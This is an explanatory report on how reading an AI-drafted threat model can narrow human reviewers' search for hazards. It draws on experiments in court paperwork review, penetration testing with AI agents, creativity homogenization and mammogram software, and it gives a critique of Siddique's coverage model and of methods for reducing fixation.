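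People can notice that an AI has overlooked an entire category. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 21 people a tool that suggests past AI incidents relevant to a new product. Participants considered a wider range of risks after using it. They also pointed out considerations missing from the tool's scheme for comparing products with incidents, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the researchers added 13 dimensions as a result. However, the researchers were asking for feedback on the tool, which invites criticism in a way that a polished threat model may not. Participants had also had more time to think about the product by then.

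Volunteers may also be unusually willing to look beyond an AI's suggestions. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to sign up for tests of harm-finding tools. Reviewers with several drafts to approve before a deadline may be much less willing to look further.

### Court cases with a fixed checklist

The best evidence against narrowing comes from a study of court paperwork. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Someone at the court must still check the paperwork. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant for this task and tested it with 66 law students.

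Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the company had met each of seven legal requirements, such as providing evidence of when the person last made a payment. About half the students also saw the assistant's answer for each requirement, with supporting quotations from the case documents. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 26 per cent less time.

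The table shows how many of the real defects each group found.

| Requirement | Cases with a defect | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – |
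| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – |

Worledge and colleagues count this as equal or better detection on six of the seven requirements, but two of those six had no defects to find. Detection rose for three of the five requirements that did have defects, stayed level for one and fell for one. Together, the percentages imply that students found 67 of the 89 defects without AI and 75 with it. Six of the eight extra defects concerned the amount requested, so the gain is less broad than "six of seven" suggests.

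Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, although they sometimes accepted a wrong answer where unaided students were right. The time limit may have exaggerated the benefit. When a student ran out of time, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slow readers would miss defects that faster ones had time to catch.

Still, the result is quite different from that of the code review experiment, and the form that students filled in probably explains much of the difference. Both groups saw the same seven questions. If the assistant overlooked a defect in the debtor's address, it answered one of those questions wrongly, but the student still had to answer it too. The student knew where to look, and the quotations made the answer easy to check. But if a threat model omits a hazard, such as wrongly refused refunds in the draft for the refund agent, nothing on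 the page prompts the reviewer to look for it.

The court experiment could not have detected narrowing outside the seven requirements, because Worledge and colleagues scored only the seven answers. Suppose the documents in one case suggested that the company had confused two people with the same name, which none of the questions covers. A student might notice this while searching the documents for a payment date, and might be less likely to notice it when the assistant has already found the date.

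An overseer can make part of a review more like the court's task by turning it into a form with required questions. For the refund agent, the questions might be which customers could be treated unfairly, what happens when warehouse records are late, and who can send the agent instructions. A reviewer would have to answer these even if the AI's draft had left out the related hazards.

It also seems to matter that the form requires an answer every time. The policy experts in Choi and colleagues' second task had a fixed list of 20 topics, yet they still added fewer labels of their own when they could see GPT-4's. They did not have to decide whether each topic applied to each paragraph, so they could read GPT-4's two or three labels, find them reasonable, and move on.

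## Do people who use the same AI find the same things?

Organisations often ask several people to review a safety document so that each can catch what the others miss. This works only if the reviewers miss different things. An AI could help each reviewer find more hazards and still leave the group with fewer in total, because it gives them all the same extra hazards and may lead them all to overlook the same other ones.

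In the earlier invented example, a person working without the AI's draft finds 26 of the system's 50 hazards. A person who reads the draft first ends up with 34, the 30 it lists plus 4 others. The table extends the example to larger groups, assuming that people who work without the draft find hazards independently of one another.

| Number of reviewers | Total without the draft | Total after reading the draft, if people's own finds are independent | Total after reading the draft, if everyone finds the same four |
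|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| 3 | 44 | 40 | 34 |
| 5 | 48 | 43 | 34 |

One reviewer finds many more hazards with the draft. With two reviewers the advantage disappears, and five reviewers find between 5 and 14 more hazards without the draft. Real reviewers with similar training would overlap even without an AI, so the totals without the draft are too high, but the draft's advantage would still shrink as the group grew.

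The same thing can happen whenever many people take advice from one source. According to *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that relying on the same algorithmic advice can benefit each person while making society worse off. For instance, if every employer chooses staff with the same test, each may hire better people than before, but a good candidate who fails the test has nowhere else to apply.

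### Forty penetration testers

*Beyond Automation* is the closest experiment on whether people who use the same AI find the same things. Its participants were 40 penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The researchers paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent (Claude Code running a DeepSeek model). Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The counts include only weaknesses that the researchers could confirm from the evidence of each test.

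| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found per tester (average) | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Weaknesses found per tester (median) | 14 | 2 |
| High or critical weaknesses per tester (average) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Distinct weaknesses found by the whole group | 104 | 62 |
| Distinct weaknesses that the other group missed | 58 | 16 |
| Testers who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

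The AI helped testers both individually and as a group. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI found more weaknesses and scored higher for severity, although the highest score went to a tester without it. Together, the testers with AI found 42 more distinct weaknesses than those without.

But the 20 testers with AI missed 16 of the 62 weaknesses that the unaided testers found, or about a quarter. Experts rated ten of the 16 as high severity and one as critical, which is about the same proportion of serious weaknesses as in the unaided testers' findings overall. Chance must account for some of the 16, since two groups of unaided testers would also each find things that the other missed. The experiment had no second group with AI, so it is unknown how many of the 16 another 20 assisted testers would have found.

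The routes that testers took are a clearer sign that they were searching in similar ways. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 entered by the same route. Two of the three unaided testers who got there used a different route, by which no assisted tester succeeded. Only one assisted tester's AI even tried it, and only because the tester told it to. When the attempt failed, the AI changed its approach and got in by the route that the others had used. (Three unaided testers are too few to show how people usually get in without an AI, and the popular route may simply have been the easiest.)

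Testers could also steer the AI away from its usual path. The researchers recorded 1,131 interventions by testers, and about a third changed what the AI was working on or added a new line of attack. When one tester's AI reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A reviewer who treats an AI's draft as complete would be doing the same as the second tester.

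The researchers also ran the same AI without a person. It found 22 weaknesses, well above the average for either group, but never reached the internal network. Judging by the researchers' catalogue of 128 distinct weaknesses, none of the 40 testers reported eight of those 22. So what this AI found depended partly on who was directing it, and people who use it may not all find the same weaknesses.

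### Comparing overlap at equal numbers

Based on the averages, the testers with AI reported 306 findings in total and the unaided testers reported 112. An average of 2.9 assisted testers found each of their group's 104 distinct weaknesses, compared with 1.8 unaided testers for each of theirs. This greater overlap doesn't by itself show that the AI made people's findings more alike.

However, repeats become more common as the number of findings grows, even if nothing else changes. A room of 306 people will contain more shared birthdays than a room of 112, but not because the people in it have more in common. The assisted testers could have repeated one another more simply because they found so much more in the same network, even if they searched just as independently as the unaided testers.

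A fair comparison would draw 112 of the assisted group's 306 findings at random and count the distinct weaknesses they cover. A count well below the unaided group's 62 would mean the AI had made the findings more alike, while a count above 62 would mean the findings were more varied with AI.

The published totals allow either result. If the 306 findings were spread as evenly as possible, so that nearly every weakness was found by three different testers, a random 112 of them would cover about 77 weaknesses. If they were spread as unevenly as possible, with everybody finding the same ten or so weaknesses and nearly all the others found by just one tester each, the 112 would cover about 45. The experiment shows that assisted testers tended to enter by the same route, but not that their findings overlapped more overall than the same number of unaided findings would. The researchers could make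 this comparison because they know who found what.

The size of the group also matters. Half of the unaided testers found no more than two weaknesses each, and the other half supplied at least 92 of the group's 112 findings. The variety in the unaided group therefore came mostly from its stronger members. An organisation with two or three reviewers, rather than 20, could easily have no one like them.

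### Working with an AI and reviewing its draft

The testers worked with an AI rather than reviewing a draft it had already written. All 20 began by giving it the whole task, so most of the similarity in their routes may have come from how the AI tends to work rather than from changes in the testers' own thinking. A reviewer who receives an AI-drafted threat model starts after the AI has finished searching, so what matters there is which hazards the reviewer thinks of next.

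Overlap between people who read the same draft is harmful when they miss the same hazards that the draft left out, but not when they simply keep the same entries from it. Neither the code review experiment nor the penetration test can distinguish these two kinds of overlap.

A draft could make people's findings more alike than working with an AI does, because everyone reads the same text, whereas each tester had a separate exchange with the AI and could redirect it. But a draft could also have less effect, because a reviewer still does the rest of the search without the AI's help.

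### Duplicate bug reports

People outside the laboratory also seem to find the same things when they use AI. Volunteers and companies around the world report security bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to a small group of maintainers. Willy Tarreau, a software developer who sees these reports, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This rose to about ten a week over the following year, and to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. The list was also getting duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which Tarreau says had never happened before.

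The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page now tells anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public knowledge. Its stated reason is that several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day.

Growth alone would produce some of these duplicates. Going from ten reports a week to ten a day means seven times as many reports and about 49 times as many pairs that might match. Still, the kernel contains so much code that reports of the same bug on the same day suggest people's tools are leading them to the same places. Maintainers therefore hear quickly about the bugs that an attacker with the same tools would find, but having more people run these tools doesn't uncover the bugs the tools overlook.

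### Early experiments with images and stories

Most research on AI and variety concerns creative work. Two experiments from 2024 started much of the discussion. Both used AI models now several generations old, so they are better evidence of how people respond to suggestions than of what current AI would suggest.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch characters for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone saw an example robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people then worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney, an AI image generator.

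The results imply that a typical sketch repeated about 24 per cent of the robot's features when people had no help, 33 per cent when they had image search, and 35 per cent when they had AI. Most of the increase in copying seen with AI also occurred with image search. People with AI also tended to produce fewer sketches, of fewer kinds, but the evidence for those differences was weaker. A typical unaided sketch was of a kind that about 14 per cent of the other participants had also drawn, compared with about 17 per cent for a sketch made with AI.

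The copying seems to have started with what people typed. Of their 117 requests to the AI, 52 repeated a word from the instructions and 67 mentioned a robot or chatbot. The AI then returned many pictures of humanoid robots like the one in the example. A reviewer who has read a draft about fraud might similarly ask the AI how else a fraudster could trick the refund agent. The AI could then list ten more frauds without mentioning customers whom the agent wrongly refuses.

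Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also noticed what they call fixation displacement. One participant abandoned robots, prompted the AI with "goddess", and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled the AI's pictures. The drawings scored low for fixation because they had little in common with the example robot, but the participant had only switched from copying the example to copying the AI. A reviewer could likewise move beyond the draft's categories and then stay within those of the AI's next answer. An experiment would miss this if it measured only how closely the reviewer's additions resembled the draft.

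People who copy more from an AI can still have more varied ideas. In *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, Ge and Hou (2025) had 84 design students plan an exhibition using either ChatGPT, to make images from written descriptions, or Midjourney, to alter existing images. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ChatGPT users scored higher for variety (3.9 against 2.7), but also for repeating features of the AI's images (3.8 against 3.0). The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether either tool was better than none.

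In the other 2024 experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

Readers rated the stories 5.4 per cent more novel when writers could get one idea from an AI, and 8.1 per cent more novel when they could get up to five. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained most, while high scorers gained little. But stories by people who could use AI were more similar to each other. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with up to five. These increases were roughly a tenth of the range among unaided stories, which spanned only about 8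 points from least to most typical.

GPT-4 wrote new ideas for each writer who asked, and the stories still became more alike. So even if every reviewer gets a freshly generated draft, their lists might be less varied than those of reviewers who saw no draft.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which a choice that benefits each person leaves the group worse off. Similarly, using the AI makes a reviewer's own list longer and better, and the drawback appears only when somebody combines that list with the other reviewers' lists.

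*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) measured both how varied each person's ideas were and how much ideas differed between people. Its 36 participants did two creative tasks with ChatGPT and two with a creativity tool that did not use AI, producing 1,271 ideas. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. But each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool, so someone checking only their own list would not have noticed the similarity to other people's ideas.

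### How large the effect is

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who used AI with people who didn't. They found that different people's work was more alike when they used AI. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation.

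Suppose we score each piece of work by how similar it is to other people's, and the scores follow a bell curve. A randomly chosen piece made with AI would then score higher than a randomly chosen piece made without it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider the effect small in any single case but potentially important when very large numbers of people use similar systems.

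The size of the effect depended on the task. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the analysis sorted the studies into four types:

- open-ended thinking, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip
- generating ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport
- writing
- visual art

The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem. It was weaker in open-ended thinking, with no strong evidence that it differed among open-ended thinking, writing and art. Listing the hazards of a particular system is most like generating ideas for a defined problem, because the system limits which answers make sense. Hazard reviewers may therefore be more prone to the effect than the average suggests, though none of the evidence comes from hazard analysis.

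A few studies also tested people on new tasks after they had stopped using AI, and the results suggested that their ideas stayed more alike. In *Farsight*, people listed more harms on their own after using a tool that suggested harms. Both findings could be true if people learn a useful way to search for harms but all learn the same one.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found a much larger loss of variety. People who used AI scored somewhat higher for creativity than people who did not (*g* = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (*g* = −0.86). Because *g* is almost the same as *d*, this loss is more than twice as large as the one de Rooij and Biskjaer found. Some researchers measure variety by calculating how similar texts are, while others ask experts to judge it. The direction of the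 effect is fairly well established, but an overseer cannot use either figure to estimate how many more hazards a group of reviewers would miss.

### Studies that found gains

Other research has found that AI makes people's work more creative. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combined 44 studies and found an average gain of *g* = 0.54, with larger gains for non-experts. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found no general change in designers' creative thinking after short-term use of AI, but those new to the tools showed more divergent thinking than those who had used them before.

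*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports that AI can reduce fixation. In one experiment, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China, first sketching ideas and then completing one design. Using AI at the sketching stage raised experts' ratings of novelty by 0.8 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, where the average rating was only 1.7. Design students and other students benefited about equally, but both groups took four to eight minutes longer with AI. A field experiment with professional designers also found a gain from using AI at the sketching stage. The paper's explanation is that people normally search near what they already know and become attached to their first idea, whereas an AI can quickly show them combinations they would not have imagined.

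This result and the one with the chatbot sketches can both be true, because the two experiments measured different things. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features repeated from an example, while in the poster experiment, experts rated each design for novelty. A poster can be more novel than anything its designer would have made alone and still resemble the posters of other people who used the same AI. Doshi and Hauser found this combination in a single set of stories.

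Gains of this kind would be valuable in a safety review. A reviewer who had only thought about fraud would benefit from an AI that mentioned unfair refusals, even if it mentioned them to every other reviewer too. But the review would suffer if all of them then spent their remaining time on unfair refusals and nobody asked what happens when the warehouse records are late.

### Different words and different companies

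Lists can look more varied than they are. *Creative link between words and ideas* describes an analysis of 372,793 applicants' essays. After ChatGPT appeared, the wording of the essays became more varied while the ideas became more alike, and controlled experiments confirmed that using AI could cause both changes. Readers still judged the later essays more creative because of their varied wording.

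An overseer comparing two hazard lists could make the same mistake. One reviewer might write that "a malicious email could redirect the agent", and another that "untrusted correspondence may compromise payment decisions". These describe one hazard, but someone skimming the lists or using a simple text comparison would count two. *Beyond Automation* avoided this by counting findings as the same if they shared a target, weakness and result. Threat models need a similar rule, such as treating two entries as the same hazard if they share a cause and a harm.

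Giving each reviewer an AI from a different company may not help much either. Dolan describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which 22 chatbots and 102 people took the same tests of verbal creativity. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. Making the chatbots more random mostly produced nonsense. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) also finds that spreading users across several AI companies does not restore the variety a group loses when its members use AI. These results concern creative ideas, but they fit the earlier evidence that models from different companies omit many of the same items.

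The same paper draws on research on group problem-solving. Groups do best when they keep a pool of independently produced ideas for a while instead of settling on one approach early. Subgroups that share only some of their ideas also tend to outperform groups in which everyone is in contact with everyone else. A draft that every reviewer reads on the first morning exposes them all to the same ideas before any of them has produced a list. An AI they all consult during the week could do the same more gradually, even if they never speak to one another.

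## When does showing the draft first reduce the total found?

Seeing the draft first reduces the total found only if the reviewer loses more hazards to narrowing than the draft adds to what they would have found alone. Four quantities decide this:

- *d* is the share of all real hazards that the draft lists
- *a* is the share of those listed hazards that the person would find unaided
- *b* is the share of the off-draft hazards that the person would find unaided
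- *r* is the share of the off-draft hazards that the person finds after reading the draft

A person working alone covers *da* + (1 − *d*)*b* of all the hazards. A person who reads the draft first and keeps every real hazard on it covers *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*. Reading the draft first therefore gives the higher total when

*d*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *d*)(*b* − *r*)

The left side is what the draft adds, and the right side is what narrowing takes away. In the earlier example with 50 hazards, the draft added 12 and narrowing took away 4.

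A reader who keeps everything on the draft can't finish with fewer hazards than the draft lists. So reading it first can reduce the total only if the reader would have found more hazards alone than the draft lists. If the draft lists 70 per cent of the hazards and the reader would find 50 per cent alone, the total rises from 50 to 70 per cent even if the reader adds nothing.

Combining the draft with a list that the person wrote unaided covers *d* + (1 − *d*)*b*, which is (1 − *d*)(*b* − *r*) more than draft-first work covers. Combining therefore finds more whenever the draft narrows the search, provided that the person searches just as hard. But people may search less hard if they know that a computer will check after them. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, cited in Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people looked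 over less of an image when computer marks were due to follow than when there were none.

If reviewers keep only a share *k* of the draft's real hazards, the gain shrinks to *d*(*k* − *a*), and it becomes a loss when *k* is below *a*. This may have happened in the mammogram studies by Alberdi and colleagues, where readers did slightly worse with the software even on cancers it had marked correctly, though that gap could be chance. Readers with the software recalled 52 per cent of all 30 cancers, and other readers without it recalled 68 per cent. Reviewers of threat models probably keep more, because an entry in a draft stays there until somebody deletes it, while a mark on a mammogram only suggests where to look.

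### As drafts become more complete

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. A person working alone finds 60 per cent of the hazards the AI's draft would list and 60 per cent of the rest. After reading the draft, the person finds only 20 per cent of the hazards it leaves out. The table shows the total found for drafts of different lengths.

| Hazards in the draft | Person alone | Draft-first | Unaided list combined with the draft | Lost by reading first |
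|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 44 | 72 | 28 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 70 | 60 | 76 | 88 | 12 |
| 90 | 60 | 92 | 96 | 4 |

With a draft of 30 hazards, the total found would be higher if the person worked without the AI than if they read its draft first. The totals are equal at 50 hazards, and beyond that reading the draft first helps. Reading first still finds fewer hazards than combining the draft with a list the person wrote before seeing it, but this loss shrinks as the draft gets longer, because the draft leaves out fewer hazards that the person could miss.

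*r* may fall below 20 per cent as the draft improves. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled the same kind of mammogram software and warned that readers might become less attentive if they saw it as more dependable. In the example, improving the draft from 70 hazards to 75 would lower the total from 76 to 75 if overseers stopped searching for others. A large improvement would still raise the total, since a draft of 90 hazards guarantees at least 90.

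The benefit of a better draft also depends on which hazards it adds. In an invented example, Strigini and colleagues divided cancers into easy ones, which made up 90 per cent, and difficult ones. Readers missed 14 per cent of the easy cancers when the software marked them and 18 per cent when it did not. For the difficult cancers, the figures were 40 and 90 per cent. Cutting the software's failures to mark easy cancers by 90 per cent lowered the share of all cancers that readers missed only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1 per cent, although they were much rarer. Similarly, a longer draft helps little if it adds hazards that reviewers would have found anyway.

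### Siddique's model

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique uses a similar calculation to argue that seeing an AI's draft first can make a safety analysis worse than using no AI. In the example, a person working alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and an AI finds 65 per cent. Four mechanisms then reduce the person's ability to find what the AI missed, and Siddique multiplies their effects.

| Mechanism | Share of the person's ability that remains | Coverage once this is included |
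|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| The draft frames the scope of the search | 80% | 89% |
| Checking the draft takes most of the reviewer's effort | 30% | 72% |
| The reviewer drops findings that the AI did not make | 70% | 70% |
| Managers allow less time | 60% | 68% |

Multiplying the four percentages leaves the reviewer with about 10 per cent of their original ability. They find 0.10 × 0.85, or about 9 per cent, of the off-draft hazards, so the final coverage is

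0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

This total of 68 per cent is 17 percentage points below the 85 per cent the person would have found alone. The effort spent on checking accounts for more than half of the drop from 95 per cent.

Among the other ways of working that Siddique compares, coverage is 0.88 when people and the AI work independently and then merge their lists, and 0.90 when a person makes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps in it. When the AI only formats documents and checks references to standards, coverage is 0.84, slightly below the 0.85 for a person working alone, because the AI's tasks may end up including some safety reasoning.

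### Problems with the comparison

Siddique acknowledges that all the percentages in the table are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique says the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but some of those conclusions depend on the formulas treating each way of working differently.

Siddique also makes an arithmetical error in stating that draft-first work matches the person alone once the AI finds 74 per cent of hazards. With the paper's own formula and values, the break-even point is about 84 per cent, and an AI that found 74 per cent would bring final coverage to only 76 per cent. The correction makes draft-first work look worse for this very capable person, but the threshold depends heavily on how much the person finds alone. It falls to 47 per cent for somebody who finds 50 per cent. The AI needs to find almost as much as the person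 would have because Siddique's reviewers add so little to the draft.

The 0.88 for independent work comes from three people and an AI, while the 0.68 for draft-first work comes from one person and an AI. In Siddique's formula, giving the draft to three reviewers raises 0.68 to 0.73. Cutting the independent team to one person lowers 0.88 to 0.84, which is impossible because that person finds 0.85 alone and the merged list includes everything they found. The error arises because Siddique subtracts 12 percentage points from the independent team's score for blind spots that people and AI share, but not from the person's own score or the draft-first score.

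The human-first figure of 0.90 leaves out the effect of shorter deadlines on the person's initial analysis, although Siddique's description includes it. Applying the same 40 per cent cut in time lowers it to 0.67, just below the draft-first figure. A 15 per cent cut, which Siddique considers typical for independent work, gives 0.81. In the model, human-first reviewers also accept only 70 per cent of what the AI suggests, whereas draft-first reviewers keep all of it. The model therefore doesn't show that human-first is better, although Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the computer's marks.

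### The same person with the same hours

A fairer comparison would give one person the same time under each arrangement. Suppose that person has 40 hours, and checking the AI's entries takes 28 of them, or 70 per cent, as Siddique assumes. The person has to check the entries whether they read them before or after searching, so only 12 hours remain to look for hazards in either case.

Siddique assumes that the number of hazards a person finds is proportional to the time they spend. This is unlikely, because people tend to find the easy ones early. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier studies, describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which software testers under time pressure found fewer defects but worked more efficiently. Mäntylä and Itkonen concluded that several hurried testers together could find 71 per cent more defects for the same total effort,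 though somebody would have to remove the duplicates.

The table below therefore shows two versions. In the version with diminishing returns, the person has the same chance each hour of finding any given hazard they have not yet found. Both versions use Siddique's figures for what the person and the AI each find alone. In both, the losses from framing and dropped findings apply only when the person reads the draft first.

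| How the person spends 40 hours | Finds proportional to time | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Searching alone, without AI | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Reading and checking the draft, then searching | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| Searching, then checking and adding the AI's list | 73.9% | 80.2% |

The difference between reading the draft first and combining the lists is now 4 to 7 percentage points, down from 20. Most of the loss comes from the 28 hours spent on checking, which changing the order can't prevent. This person would do best without the AI. With diminishing returns, combining the lists beats working alone only if checking leaves at least 18 hours for the search.

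These results depend on the person being much better than the AI. If the person alone would find only half the hazards, an AI that finds 65 per cent raises the total whether the person sees its draft before or after their own search.

### How much ability readers keep

Without the AI, Siddique's person covers 85 per cent of hazards. For draft-first work to match this, the reader would have to find 57 per cent of the off-draft hazards:

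(0.85 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.57

That is 67 per cent of the person's unaided ability, whereas Siddique assumes that only 10 per cent remains.

The mammogram studies provide a rough check on the 10 per cent in Siddique's example. Readers with the software did 46 per cent as well as readers without it on cancers the software left unmarked, and 80 per cent as well on cancers where its only marks were in the wrong place. The combined figure is about 68 per cent. The groups differed in ways the researchers did not control, but these figures are all much higher than 10 per cent. At 68 per cent, which happens to be almost exactly the break-even figure, Siddique's example would give neither a clear gain nor a clear loss.

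Mammogram readers work quickly through many images, and a reviewer who must check every entry in a long draft could lose more than they do. In code review, readers found an estimated 14 per cent or so of the issues the AI missed, but that estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

### Hazards that are hard for both

Siddique's draft-first formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the AI listed it, so *a* and *b* are both 0.85. If the AI mostly misses hazards that people also struggle to find, *b* will be lower and combining the lists will add less. The combined list would cover only 85 per cent of the hazards if the person found everything the AI finds, and all of them if the person found everything the AI misses. The figure of 95 per cent depends on the person's omissions being independent of the AI's.

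An experiment on railway signalling software shows that this overlap can vary between systems. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed results from 63 students who looked for faults in two simulated programs. Some students read the code, while others tested how the program behaved. Each program contained eight planted faults, and either method could reveal any of them.

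We can estimate *a* and *b* by treating a typical tester as the AI and a typical code checker as the person. In the first program, a checker would find 60 per cent of the faults that the tester found and 58 per cent of those that the tester missed. In the second, a checker would find 49 per cent of the faults that the tester found and 64 per cent of those that the tester missed. For one fault in the second program, the miss rate was 94 per cent among testers and 15 per cent among checkers.

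Pairing one checker with one tester therefore worked especially well on the second program, missing about 18 per cent of the faults. Two checkers would have missed 25 per cent and two testers 33 per cent. One of each would have missed 22 per cent if the two methods had missed faults independently.

For the refund agent, the people who know about late warehouse records might be like the checkers on the second program, good at finding the hazards the AI tends to miss. A reviewer with only general security knowledge might miss mostly the same hazards as the AI.

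### When the lost hazards are severe

So far every hazard has counted equally. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be good at finding faults that seldom matter and poor at finding those that cause most failures, so they also measure each method by how much it improves reliability. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) instead counts the future cost that finding a fault avoids. The condition for a net gain works with either measure if *d*, *a*, *b* and *r* become shares of the total harm instead of the number of hazards.

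When the draft lists 90 of the 100 hazards, reading it first adds 36 hazards to those a person would find alone and loses 4. The loss outweighs the gain if the lost hazards are, on average, more than nine times as severe as the added ones. For example, if each of the 36 would cost the company $1,000 a year, and each of the 4 would expose customers' bank details and cost $20,000, reading the draft first would prevent $36,000 of harm but miss $80,000 that the person would have prevented alone. With a draft that lists 70 hazards, the lost hazards would need to be only 2.3 times as severe to cancel the gain.

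Accounting for severity could also favour the draft, if it contains serious hazards that people overlook. Earlier studies conflict on whether AI reviewers miss the important concerns or the minor ones. But combining the draft with an unaided list keeps both the 36 and the 4, so the possibility that the draft omits a few very severe hazards is a further reason to spend some time on an unaided search.

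The total number of hazards found can mislead an overseer who is worried about one catastrophic hazard. If the draft omits that hazard, the person in the example has a 60 per cent chance of finding it without seeing the draft and a 20 per cent chance after reading it, whether the draft lists 30 other hazards or 90.

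## Which ways of reducing fixation work?

Methods for reducing fixation, called defixation methods, mostly come from experiments on design and creativity, where a method succeeds if people copy less from an example or have more original ideas. To work on an AI-drafted threat model, a method would have to help reviewers find a larger share of the hazards missing from the draft. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this, so whether these methods would work on threat models can only be inferred from other tasks.

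The table ranks the methods by how strong the evidence is that they help people get beyond what they have seen.

| Rank | Method | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naming what to avoid and telling people to look elsewhere | Several experiments in which it worked, and at least one in which it failed |
| 2 | Showing unusual examples | A pooled analysis of 43 studies, with gains in novelty rather than range |
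| 3 | Asking what the AI's output assumes | One experiment with 214 people, which did not count omissions |
| 4 | Prompting people to change category | Fewer typical ideas in one design task |
| 5 | Supplying analogies and restatements of the problem | Less copying in a group of ten |
| 6 | Building prototypes | Less copying of physical products |
| 7 | General warnings | One success with puzzles, failures elsewhere |
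| 8 | Showing several examples, or less of each | Conflicting results |
| 9 | Taking a break | No clear benefit from 23 minutes |
| 10 | Giving reviewers AI-written objections | No test of what reviewers then find |

### Warnings and instructions

Smith and colleagues warned some students that examples can restrict creativity, but those students still copied from the examples. The warning did not mention the legs, antennae and tails that the example creatures had in common. A student could draw a creature with wings and a trunk, feel that it was very different from the examples, and still give it four legs and a tail.

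In *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (2003), Chrysikou and Weisberg gave 89 undergraduates two of the problems from the 1991 experiments, the bicycle rack and the coffee cup. One group saw only the problem. A second also saw a flawed example with a description of its flaws, and a third saw the flawed example with an instruction not to reproduce the flaws. The group that saw the example without the instruction copied it, flaws included. The group with the instruction copied significantly less, and its designs were no closer to the example than those of people who had never seen it. All these students were thinking aloud, which might have made them more careful, but the instruction also worked in a second experiment with 60 people who worked silently (Chrysikou and Weisberg, *Following the wrong footsteps*, 2005).

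Naming a flaw and telling people to avoid it reduced fixation, but naming it was not enough by itself, and neither was giving a reason. Instructions to avoid a flaw had failed in 1991, when people copied a feature that their instructions ruled out. Expertise may explain the difference. The 1991 participants were engineering students and professional engineers, while Chrysikou and Weisberg's had no design training, and designers seem to fixate most on examples from their own field. If expertise is the explanation, instructions would help expert reviewers least.

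A general warning can work when the better answer is easy to see. In a classic series of puzzles, people measure out water with jars of different sizes. After several puzzles that need the same long method, most people keep using it on a puzzle that has a much shorter solution. Abraham Luchins found that telling people "don't be blind" reduced this by about 55 per cent. But unlike the shorter solution, which anyone can see by looking at the jars again, the hazards a draft omits will not be visible to a reviewer who rereads it.

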